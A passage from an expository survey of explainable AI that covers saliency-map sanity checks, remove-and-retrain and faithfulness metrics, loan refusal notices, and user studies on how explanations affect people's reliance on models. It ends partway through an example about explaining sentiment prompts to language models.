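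Researchers have needed post hoc methods to check whether some models described as intrinsically interpretable really are. The final layer of a concept bottleneck model may be a simple sum, but an opaque network computes the numbers it adds. Additive models and point scores avoid this problem as long as their inputs are plain facts such as income and age.

### Explanations that can be checked

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* answers the critics with an argument about what justifies a belief. One view requires that people be able to inspect the reasons for the belief, which favours readable models, while another requires only that the belief come from a process with a record of reliability. Scientists often rely on instruments and simplified theories whose workings they can't fully follow, and the paper argues that they can treat post hoc explanations the same way, as long as they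 acknowledge the approximation and test what follows from it.

The X-ray study discussed earlier fits this description. Its heat maps only had to suggest an experiment that could have proved them wrong, in this case swapping the laterality markers, so they didn't have to match the model perfectly.

This defence, however, covers only scientists who study nature with supervised models, and it assumes they have access to those models. A defendant who wants to challenge a COMPAS score can't change the inputs and run the tool again. With a rule list, she could check the decision herself using only her age, sex and criminal record. The argument for readable models is strongest in cases like hers, where the person affected has to take the explanation on trust. Post hoc explanations are easier to defend when someone independent can test them.

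## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels, but they usually have no correct explanation to compare a model's explanation with. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), because checking an explanation requires knowing how the model behaves, and people ask for explanations because they don't know. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. One review counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, according to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026).

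The difficulty would remain even if we knew the model completely, because occlusion and Shapley values give different scores even for the loan rule, and both sets of scores are correct. A test of faithfulness therefore depends on what the explanation is meant to measure as well as on what the model does.

### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map after each step. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The weight test gave these results:

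| Method | Maps after the reset |
|---|---|
| Gradients, Grad-CAM | Changed clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM | Hardly changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |

The maps that hardly changed resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. Such a map could highlight a laterality marker on an X-ray only because the marker has sharp edges.

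Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, explain why Integrated Gradients maps looked similar after a model's weights were reset. One factor in each score, the difference between the input and the baseline, doesn't depend on the weights, so the outline of the picture survives. Without this factor, the maps looked random by the third layer of the reset. In a text classifier, the maps changed as soon as the researchers reset the top layer, even with the factor included, so results for photographs don't carry over to text.

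The outcome of comparing trained and untrained networks also depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, as a trained one does, and a correct map would then highlight the digit for both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore used tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for an untrained one.

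Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three models that locate objects in photographs. They found that whether an explanation method passed the sanity checks depended more on the model than on the method. For example, guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at units that replace negative values with 0. One of the three models had no such units, so guided backpropagation was identical to the plain gradient on that model, and it passed.

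If a method fails the test, its maps thus reveal little about what this network learned on this task. Passing shows even less, because a program that drew a new random picture each time would also pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the weight test, but only to complement other checks.

### Deleting the features with the highest scores

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. The test of AttnLRP on Wikipedia text worked this way. A large fall is supposed to mean that the model uses those features. But deletion can create an input unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph full of grey pixels, and that difference may cause the fall.

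Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

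Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), deals with this in four steps:

1. The explanation method scores the pixels of every training and test image.
2. A program replaces the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. The researchers train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. They measure accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the explanation method scores.

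By this measure, gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets to test 18 methods and trained five networks for each setting. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, so it left out ImageNet and used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10.

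Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose income predicts repayment perfectly and savings are irrelevant, but a badly trained model relies on savings. A faithful explanation of that model ranks savings first. If we delete savings and retrain, the new model can still predict repayment from income, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a bad score. A method that ignored the model and always ranked income first would get a perfect score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves with a similar example that a map can lose all its information about the model and still score better on ROAR.

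They also showed this on real images by blurring heat maps, which cannot add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's confounds. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached these accuracies after random deletions:

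| Share of image deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither kind of deletion uses any information about the model, yet ROAR would rank the rectangle far ahead. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels also leak information that can help the retrained network.

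Cai and colleagues attribute much of the low rating ROAR gives explanation methods to negative scores. A pixel that is evidence for "dog" can get a negative score for that class if it is even stronger evidence for "wolf". ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels stay in the image, and the retrained network can learn to recognise dogs from them. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead and retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

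Under the new test, Integrated Gradients came first on three small image datasets but did no better than random on a transformer trained on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues count the small-scale results in the test's favour, because theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. This reasoning is partly circular, since the test is meant to show which method is best.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can work around the lack of a known correct answer by training a model on data with a cue they added themselves, as in the earlier experiments with hospital tags on hand X-rays. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how to build such a dataset. A program pastes pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and adds a cue, such as a coloured patch. The cue matches the item's class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. There are ten classes, so a random cue would match 10%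 of the time. One set of test images has the same correlation as the training data, and another has random cues. If the model is much less accurate on the set with random cues, it was relying on the cue.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that the model uses. A model may never learn to use a cue planted in the data, and an explanation that gives the unused cue a score of 0 is then faithful. It is therefore essential to check that the model uses the cue before testing explanations against it.

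Some benchmarks measure the model's use of a feature directly. FunnyBirds consists of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, so a program can produce the same bird without its beak and avoid the artefacts that a grey patch would cause. It defines the true importance of a part as

f(x) − f(x without the part)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and report significant limitations. But their formula for true importance is the same as occlusion's. For the loan rule at (1,1), it would set the importance of both income and savings to 0 and count the Shapley values of 1/2 as errors. Even with a known model and clean removals, the benchmark's designers had to choose which question an explanation should answer.

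A planted test gives its clearest evidence when a method misses a cue that the model demonstrably uses. Success is harder to interpret because planted cues are mostly simple and few, whereas a real model may combine hundreds of weak, overlapping signals. The heat maps that usually found the hospital tag did not reliably reveal a blurred background, so success with one planted cue may not carry over to a fault that nobody planted.

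### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Other metrics need neither retraining nor a planted cue. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output we want to explain. *Infidelity* tests whether an explanation's scores φ predict what happens when the input changes by an amount I:

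infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ·I is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower is better.

The other two metrics apply to an explanation that names a set of features R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

An explanation does well if its sufficiency score is low, meaning that the named features alone almost preserve the output, and its comprehensiveness score is high, meaning that the output falls when those features are removed.

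Take the explanation "income" for the applicant at (1,1). If we keep only income, the model still approves, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible. If we remove income, the model also approves, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible. For the stricter lender, who requires both conditions, the verdicts swap:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
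|---|---|---|
| "Income", original rule | 0 | 0 |
| "Income", stricter rule | 1 | 1 |
| "Income and savings", either rule | 0 | 1 |

Naming both features gets the best score on both metrics. But an explanation that names every feature always has perfect sufficiency, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same length.

Infidelity can disagree with itself, because the evaluator chooses which changes to average over. For the applicant at (1,1) under the original rule, the results are:

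| Change to the input | Occlusion scores (0 and 0) | Shapley values (1/2 and 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0 | 1/4 |
| Remove both together | 1 | 0 |

Occlusion performs best in the first row, and Shapley values perform best in the second. In each row, the best method is the one whose definition matches the kind of change being tested.

### Opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations of a single output in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, which we can call A to D, and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the output by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. They compare three explanations, and treat the two highest-scoring features as the ones each explanation names:

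| Scores for A, B, C, D | Features named | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 match the effects of single removals exactly, so their infidelity is 0. But A needs other features to have much effect. With only A and B present, the output is 1, so that explanation has the worst sufficiency. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

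To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues describe a test by three choices:

- Its comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model.
- Its assessment rule determines which responses count in the explanation's favour.
- Its aggregation combines the results into one number, usually by an average or a correlation.

They rewrite eight published metrics in this form. Comprehensiveness and a common deletion test, for example, use the same assessment rule, a fall in output, but their comparisons differ because the deletion test removes features step by step and averages the falls. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it also changes the model.

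### A bank's reasons for refusing loans

Shanklin and colleagues apply the scheme to a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure chooses which reasons to give in the refusal notices that US law requires. It groups related entries into factors, such as credit history, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

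Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference applicant's values, then favours the notice whose named factors correlate best with the resulting falls in the score.

The choice of reference applicant affects the result. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable reference applicant, at the 75th percentile of each variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an excellent customer. The bank's procedure allows this choice.

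Explanations are harder to judge when factors interact. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either entry named on the notice. If the credit-use entry were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

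We can also score the bank's notice against an alternative:

| Reasons named | Total Shapley share | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments, heavy credit use | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Sufficiency supports the bank's choice, but comprehensiveness supports the alternative and better suits an applicant who wants to know which corrections would help most. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail, however, when factors interact. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how the bank should rank interacting factors.

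### An incomplete definition or a poor measure

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but an explanation that cites "income" might mean that the decision depended on income or that income was enough for it. On this view, there is no single correct metric, and an evaluator should ask which claim matters for the use at hand.

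A rival view is that many metrics disagree because they measure badly. Sarpong and Commey recount a study by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly. The method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another, and some results depended strongly on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics for written explanations also disagreed on about 48% of the cases in one question set.

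The loan rule supports Shanklin and colleagues' argument. Both scores for "income" are exact, so better measurement wouldn't bring them together, and each answers a question an applicant might ask. But their argument doesn't justify every metric. They reject measurement error as the source of disagreement partly because their scheme reproduces each metric exactly, but it would reproduce a badly chosen formula just as exactly. A metric needs to check a plausible claim about the model, and ROAR's tendency to give better scores to blurred maps and solid rectangles doesn't correspond to any such claim.

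A benchmark by Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, has examples of both problems. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which is another name for occlusion, to models trained on 32 datasets. One metric, the faithfulness estimate, changes features and checks whether the effects match the scores. Another, selectivity, removes features in order of their scores and tracks the output. In the largest group of results, from models with F1-scores (a measure of accuracy) of 70–75%, the averages for inputs that every model classified correctly were:

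| Method | Faithfulness estimate (high is better) | Selectivity (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |

Ablation scores twice as high as Kernel SHAP on the faithfulness estimate, while all three methods score almost the same on selectivity. Pereira and colleagues suggest that ablation scores so well because the method and the metric change features in much the same way. The high score is evidence that ablation predicts the effects of removing single features, but poor evidence that it is the better explanation for someone with a different question. The similar selectivity scores may mean that the methods are equally good at ordering features, or that the metric is not sensitive enough to distinguish them. The benchmark has no known correct answers that could show which is true.

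### What a careful evaluator would run

An evaluator should start by writing down the explanation's claim, because the claim determines the test. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was enough for approval, the evaluator should keep her income and vary the other entries. If the lender says that approval depended on her income, the evaluator should change the income and keep the rest. Both tests should use altered applications that the lender might receive. Where realistic alterations aren't possible, as with most deletions from photographs, the evaluator should repeat the test with several replacement values and check whether the ranking of explanation methods stays the same.

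Every test also needs controls that contain no information about the model. For a heat map, these include random pixels, the output of an edge detector, and random blocks about as compact as the map's own bright areas. If the controls score as well as the explanation, the test provides no evidence for the explanation. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can also randomise them with little effort, and reject a method if its maps for the task in question stay much the same.

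The best available way to check whether an explanation method can detect a suspected fault is to test it on a copy of the model deliberately trained to have a similar fault. For example, if a diagnostic network may rely on the type of scanner, the planted cue should be a slight change in texture across the whole image, not a bright tag in the corner. The evaluator must first confirm that the copy relies on the cue, then run the explanation method on that copy and on a normal one. If the method flags the cue in both, the result for the normal copy is a false alarm.

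Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where their results conflict. Averaging the results into one score would hide these conflicts. For the loan applicant at (1,1), "income" has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness, which would average to a middling score.

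## Testing whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who gets it. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved her if she were 40 instead of 25. That may be exactly true, but she can't act on it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a breast scan. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds nothing to the diagnosis or the choice of treatment.

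An explanation can also be persuasive without describing the model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. One group also read arguments that a different model had written afterwards to support each answer. In 83% of cases, they said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Another group read R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, and said the same in 56.5% of cases.

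### What the studies measure

Studies with participants mostly measure one or more of four outcomes. Suppose a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help:

| Outcome | What the officer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Guess the model's output for a new applicant |
| Noticing errors | Depart from the model on applications it gets wrong |
| Deciding better | Approve more people who repay and fewer who don't |
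| Trusting the right amount | Accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones |

Researchers divide failures of the last kind into two types. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting a wrong output or handing the system a decision it should not make. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures *under-reliance* as the share of the model's correct decisions that the person does not follow. Accuracy alone can hide both. An officer who accepts every output without judging the applications will be right 90% of the time if the model is right 90% of the time.

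A study should compare people who get predictions and explanations with people who get only predictions, because people usually decide better with a good model's prediction than without it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the prediction from the effect of the explanation by revealing them in stages.

### A formula that anyone could read

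The formula of a linear regression with a few inputs is a faithful explanation of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used such models in four experiments with 3,800 people, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same in every condition, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

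In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they followed its predictions no more closely. Following it would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

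The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight each person gave to the model's advice:

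weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.75, because they moved three quarters of the way towards it. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did.

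Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that pricing it first had made them look at it more closely. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they added a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the message corrected the model's prediction more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the distraction explanation, although the message may also have prompted people to doubt the prediction.

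The participants were members of the public using one simple kind of model, so the result may not hold for professionals. The formula did help the researchers, who could see that it overvalued bathrooms and so knew what sort of apartment would expose the fault. A formula can therefore distract someone pricing an apartment but still help an auditor find cases the model will get wrong.

### Explanations that increase over-reliance

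Fluent text may be more persuasive than a formula. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model. Its answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. "Explanation" here means details supporting the answer, which need not reflect how a model produced it. The table gives the share of cases in which people submitted the model's answer:

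| Shown with the answer | When the answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. By these figures, if half the answers were wrong, people would be correct 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have uncovered a mistake.

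Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the answers that had contradictory explanations less often than with wrong answers that had no explanation. But there were only three such questions, and the contradictions arose by chance, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

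Palod and colleagues used harder problems, from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They assigned 125 high-school graduates to five groups. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
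| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this for one-sided arguments but is less clear about traces. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points, left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and produced as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

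The same explanation can mislead some people more than others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, people without experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time. People with experience switched 36.9% of the time, and bar charts misled them more often than text did.

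### Experts reading medical images

Doctors can check an explanation against what they already know. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heat map was added, but the second gain was not significant.

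Explanations did help in an experiment by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Their system named the features that dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from moles, and marked where each appeared. It had learned these features from images annotated by dermatologists. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with only a predicted diagnosis and later with the explanations too. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

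The effect is small, with a Cohen's d (the average change divided by a standard deviation) of 0.29. The average gain was less than half an image per doctor. Accuracy improved for 34 doctors, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The doctors had always seen the images once before they saw them with explanations, so part of the gain may come from the second look.

### Averages over many experiments

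Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which involved making decisions. They measured effects with Hedges' g, a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to the results.

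A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, this time only on generative AI. The overall pattern was similar, at 0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of people or AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

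That link doesn't establish that explanations improve judgement. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Also, where the AI is more accurate than the person, any text that persuades people to accept its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at recognising its mistakes. It is more informative to compare the person and AI working together with whichever of them performs better alone, and the researchers report no such link in that comparison.

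Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether the studies in the 2024 analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people were given explanations, their results with the model, compared with the better of the person or the model alone, averaged −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps people need to learn which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes before they can use explanations to judge a model. But the 0.30 average comes from only 24 results, its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

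### What the helpful cases have in common

In most cases where explanations or similar aids improved decisions, people could check the model against something else. They could look up a fact in the sources or spot self-contradictions with simple arithmetic. The dermatologists could look at the skin to see whether a named feature was there. Feedback gave people the right answer directly. A SmoothGrad map, by contrast, shows a neurosurgeon which parts of an image the model's output was sensitive to, but offers little help in deciding whether the diagnosis follows.

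*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. Explanations prevented people from accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations made checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. This would also explain why analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance in *From Text to Trust*. That paper suggests the analyses may still not have led people to reflect critically on the task. The pattern comes from comparing studies with different tasks and participants, so it remains a hypothesis.

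### New methods or better tests

Few explainability papers at machine-learning conferences report experiments like these. For a position paper at ICML 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, analysed 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They found that 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% ran user studies. They also found that 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability.

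A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded the papers by answering 20 yes/no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. The gap between the 77% and the 11% is too large for errors of that size to explain, but the exact figures are uncertain. The 11% may also overstate the neglect, because the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. It also counted research on the internals of models, which Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt from their criticism when its main aim is scientific understanding.

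Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods, about 70% of them from universities. Of the respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 23.5% had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and only 11.8% had run a user study. Yet 44.1% said explanations had helped them significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. People may well find a tool useful for debugging without being able to test it formally, but the experiments above show that they can also find an explanation helpful when it misleads them. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

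They want researchers to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods, though they do not ask for a pause in developing methods. Their checklist for papers asks for a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness suited to that goal, a concrete use and an evaluation with the intended users. They consider three objections:

- Existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and try others. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations would consist of goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones.
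- New methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. They accept this but expect clear principles to save more effort in the long run.
- In deep learning, working methods came before theory, and the same could happen here. They answer that deep learning had benchmarks that showed whether a new method was better, and explainability research does not.

The last reply is persuasive, since researchers who cannot tell whether a method works will not find good methods by trial and error. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the promised savings are a forecast, while the dermatology system is a new method that seems to have produced a measurable benefit. The replies are also a stronger argument for evaluation than for definitions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues decided what a reader of a formula should be able to do and tested whether people could do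 it. They found, without needing a formal definition of interpretability, that a readable formula can make a model's mistakes harder to notice.

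## How general-purpose models loosen the link between model and task

Nearly all the methods and tests described so far assume that the model has one known task, such as separating melanomas from moles. A general-purpose model can translate a letter, repair a program and judge a film review with the same weights, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do. The person explaining it therefore has to supply information that a single known task would have provided.

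### What a single task supplies

First, a task supplies labels. A lender's old files are marked "repaid" or "not repaid", so everyone knows what an output of 1 means. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, and the prompt defines the task afterwards, so the model may carry out a different task from the one the user intended. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that should name the maker of the "Bluesmobile", a Dodge, but sometimes names the film the car appears in. A faithful explanation of that output would describe how the model associates cars with films.

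Training on labels may also produce features that people find easier to recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six image models, then asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, a model trained on labelled images scored 86, and four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2, the general-purpose model with the lowest score, had the features that people described most confidently. The differences in score did not correspond to how well the models performed on other tasks. But the study included only one model of that size trained on labels, and the researchers chose features for their importance in sorting photographs into labelled classes, which may have favoured that model.

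A task also limits the inputs. A loan form has fixed entries with known ranges, so an applicant at (0,0), or last year's applicants, can serve as the baseline. A prompt can be any text, and there is no typical prompt to compare it with. Deleting words can even change the task, as when removing "not" from "do not translate this" reverses the instruction.

Third, a task-specific model usually has one output score to explain. A language model scores every possible next token, and most answers contain many tokens, so somebody has to choose which score or combination of scores to explain.

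Finally, test accuracy on a set of past loans shows how well the lender's model predicts repayment, but a general-purpose model needs a separate test for every task. Its accuracy on film reviews is not evidence that its answers about loans are reliable, and that accuracy may not hold even for the same reviews if the question is worded differently.

### Asking a language model for sentiment

To find out whether film reviews are positive, a company could train a classifier on labelled reviews. The classifier gives a review x a score s(x), and the occlusion score of a word such as "superb" depends only on the classifier and the review.

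The company could instead put each review into a prompt and see which word a language model would write next. The score is then something like

s(x) = log p(A | t(x)) − log p(B | t(x))

where t is the template that surrounds the review, and A and B are the answer words, such as "good" and "bad". An explanation of this score is about the model, the template and the answer words together.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* discusses two templates for classifying the sentiment of a film review. One follows the review with "Her sentiment towards the film was", and the other with "My overall feeling was that the movie was". They seem nearly equivalent, but the language model GPT-3 was more accurate with one than with the other. The wording might matter because the first template continues the text in the voice of someone describing the reviewer, while the second continues it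 in the reviewer's own voice.

The choice of answer words can change an explanation even when the template stays the same. Imagine that removing "superb" has these effects:

| | With "superb" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "good" | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "bad" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
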